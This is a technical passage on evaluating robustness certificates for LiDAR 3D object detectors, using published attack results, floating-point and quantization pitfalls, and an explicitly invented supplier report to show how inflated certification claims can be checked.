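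A single failure does not refute a statistical certificate. If the certificate covers 99% of random perturbations, 1,000 fresh samples should produce about 10 failures, and 20 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. An attack on a smoothed model has to change the aggregated answer. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) criticizes an earlier attack on smoothing for not computing a confidence interval for the answer on the altered input.

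The share of certified objects cannot exceed the share that the detector still finds under attack, if both figures use the same objects and output property and the attack stays inside the certified set. Published attack results therefore help readers judge whether a claim is plausible. But attack papers usually report average precision (AP), which also falls when the detector adds false boxes, so a low AP alone doesn't contradict a certificate.

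Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo. One attack moves each point a Euclidean distance of at most ε, in 40 steps that use the gradient of the detection loss. A certificate that lets each coordinate change by up to the same ε covers all these scans. Their other attacks delete the 2% of points that affect the loss most, or add 164 points on KITTI and 500 on Waymo. Chandorkar and colleagues tested two pillar detectors and two voxel detectors on nuScenes and Waymo. Their versions of the three attacks try to lower a confidence score that combines class probability and IoU.

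The table shows how much AP the detectors lost, as a percentage of their AP on unaltered scans. The KITTI figures average over three classes, with ε = 10 cm for shifted points and 30 cm for added ones. The nuScenes figures are for cars.

| Dataset | Detector | Grid | Points shifted | Points removed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | PointPillars | Pillars | 92.7 | 34.9 | 10.2 |
| KITTI | SECOND | Voxels | 29.2 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
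| KITTI | Voxel R-CNN | Voxels | 19.8 | 35.2 | 8.6 |
| KITTI | PointRCNN | None | 85.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| nuScenes | PointPillars | Pillars | 10.0 | 25.9 | 85.4 |
| nuScenes | PillarNeSt | Pillars | 20.2 | 24.6 | 32.2 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | Voxels | 65.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| nuScenes | FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 38.9 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

The two studies rank PointPillars differently. Shifting points degraded it more than any other detector tested on KITTI, but less than any other on nuScenes. On Waymo, it lost 9.4% of its car AP, while CenterPoint lost 91.0%. The studies used different attacks, datasets and training, so neither ranking shows that pillars or voxels are more robust in general.

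Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness of PointPillars on KITTI to the features it computes for each point. The table gives the loss in mAP under the shifting attack.

| Features per point | ε = 5 cm | ε = 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and reflectance only | 16.2% | 35.8% |
| Plus offset from the mean of the pillar's points | 50.4% | 74.8% |
| Plus offset from the pillar's centre | 63.5% | 88.4% |
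| Plus both offsets (standard PointPillars) | 67.1% | 92.7% |

Varying the pillar width between 0.08 and 0.20 m didn't help. At 10 cm, every version lost more than 92% of its mAP. The offsets also jump when a point crosses a cell wall, so leaving them out might make a pillar detector easier to certify as well as harder to attack. These figures are relative, so they don't show how much accuracy the simpler encoder loses on unaltered scans.

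A failed attack is weak evidence for a certificate, especially with voxels. When Zhang and colleagues moved SECOND's points by up to 10 cm but kept them in their original voxels, the strongest version of the attack lowered mAP by 1.6%. Reassigning the points to voxels raised the loss to between 6% and 8%, depending on the version, and also reversing the direction of the attack raised it to as much as 29.2%. Scans made to fool PointRCNN lowered SECOND's mAP by 50.2% without using any information about SECOND. For PointPillars, however, the direct attack was much stronger than any transferred one. Tests of a voxel detector should therefore reassign the points after every attack step and include scans made to fool other detectors.

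Random noise is an even weaker test. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six detectors, including PointPillars and SECOND, on KITTI objects altered at five levels of difficulty without using gradients. The first level moved half of each object's points in random directions by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, about 4.5 cm for a car, and no detector's performance changed significantly. The second level moved random points towards the box's centre, which reduced mAP to about 75% of its original value. The fifth level deleted the outer half of the points, which reduced mAP to less than half of its original value. Robustness did not clearly depend on the type of detector. The stronger changes delete points or move them much further than a few centimetres, so they can only test certificates for deletion or large movements.

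### Compare the code with the model

A verifier usually proves a property of a network under exact arithmetic, but the vehicle runs a program that rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict the robustness claims of a complete verifier, one that in principle settles every case. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for violations among the floating-point numbers near the edge of certified regions and succeeded in up to 15% of cases on a network for handwritten digits. Subtracting a small constant from the certified radius is not a reliable fix, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein propose rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

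That fix protects the verifier's own arithmetic but doesn't guarantee that the bounds cover the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that change their behaviour with the order or precision of additions, which all the verifiers tested missed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. With ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. In 16-bit arithmetic the radii reached 0.009. Murray then added a constant of 1,000,000 to every neuron of the last hidden layer in a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy hardly changed, at 98.33%, but a search for counterexamples refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates at the standard radius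 of 0.3. Rounding therefore matters most if the software uses 16-bit numbers or if the person checking the certificate doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights.

A voxel detector also has places where a tiny rounding error causes a large change:

- **Cell walls.** A 32-bit number stores 23 bits after its leading digit, so coordinates between 64 and 128 m are about 8 micrometres apart. The problem also occurs close to the sensor. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.48 is slightly below 0.48, so in exact arithmetic that point lies in the third 0.16 m pillar. Code that divides by the 32-bit version of 0.16 gets exactly 3 and puts the point in the fourth. If the software rounds coordinates to millimetres, about one point in 160 lies on a wall along each axis. A verifier can cover such cases by treating every point within ε + 0.1 mm of a wall as able to cross it.
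- **Sampling and cell caps.** Run the detector several times on the same scan, then again with the points in a different order. If boxes appear, disappear or move noticeably, the code may sample at random or keep only the first points that reach a full cell. In that case, check how the proof handles overfull cells.
- **Sorting in NMS.** Two boxes with scores of 0.701 and 0.700 both get 179/256 if the code stores scores in 8 bits. An unstable sort may return tied boxes in either order, so the safe-set test has to count every rival within one rounding step as tied.
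- **Quantized weights.** Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the vehicle stores them in 8 bits. Each weight can then be off by about 0.004. One output of a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels uses 576 weights, so with inputs of size 1 it can change by up to 2.3. A certificate for the 32-bit weights doesn't cover this network. The verifier should use the quantized weights and add an interval for the rounding of each activation. Fixed-point arithmetic can make this easier, because integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow.

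### Test whether the claim says much

A sound certificate can still cover few objects, so the first number to check is how many objects the report excludes. On unaltered KITTI scans, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found that PointPillars missed an average of 30% of the labelled cars in a scene. If a report certifies half of the detected cars, that could be only 35% of all labelled cars. Chandorkar and colleagues leave out objects that the detector misses on the clean scan, which makes sense for measuring an attack's effect, but a certificate should state the percentage certified among both detected objects and all labelled objects. KITTI also labels only objects in the camera's view, so results on it don't cover cars behind the vehicle.

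An evaluation should also break results down by distance and by the number of points on the object. That number falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car with 1,000 points at 10 m has about 40 at 50 m. Chandorkar and colleagues use bins of 0–20, 20–35 and 35–50 m. In their tests, attacks that shifted points affected near and distant objects alike, while most other attacks worked better at a distance. Waymo puts objects with five points or fewer in a separate difficulty level, and an evaluation of a certificate could do the same.

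The last comparison is between ε and the sensor's range noise. Suppose the range error of each point is normal with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The difference between two scans of the same parked car then has a standard deviation of 2.8 cm at each point. If the car has 100 points, ε has to be about 11 cm for all of them to stay within it with 99% probability. Zhang and colleagues simulate range errors and vibration using noise with a standard deviation of 6 cm per coordinate, which would require an even larger ε. A certificate at 2 cm may still be useful against small deliberate changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will find the car again in the next scan.

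### A fictitious report

As an invented example, suppose a supplier claims that its pillar detector is "92% certified for cars at ε = 2 cm". The test set has 1,000 labelled cars. The supplier excludes 300 that the detector misses and another 200 with fewer than 20 points, then certifies 460 of the remaining 500.

The proof assigns points to 0.16 m pillars before moving them, so it omits displacements that carry a point into another pillar. It also does not cover NMS. For a car with 20 uniformly placed points, the chance that none can cross a pillar boundary is 0.5625²⁰, or about 0.001%, so almost none of the 460 certificates cover the full displacement set.

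An attack on the complete detector that reassigns points after each step makes 170 of the 460 cars disappear. At most 290 can therefore have a valid certificate at 2 cm, so the claim is false. The supplier then extends the proof to cover uncertain pillars and NMS, and certifies 210 cars. A finer search that also tries neighbouring 32-bit numbers still makes four of these 210 disappear.

In all four cases, a point lies almost exactly 2 cm from a pillar wall. The verifier's 64-bit code keeps it in its pillar, but the vehicle's 32-bit code can put it in the next one. Adding the 0.1 mm margin removes the certificates of these four cars and three others, leaving 203 certified cars.

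**Value of the claim.** The remaining certificates are mostly for nearby cars.

| Distance | Labelled cars | Detected in the unaltered scan | Certified | Share of labelled cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 300 | 285 | 150 | 50% |
| 20–35 m | 350 | 270 | 48 | 14% |
| Over 35 m | 350 | 145 | 5 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 203 | 20% |

If the sensor's range error has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the radius is also far below the 11 cm needed to cover a second scan of a car with 100 points. The supplier can claim a certificate for 20% of the labelled cars, not 92%, against displacements of up to 2 cm per coordinate.
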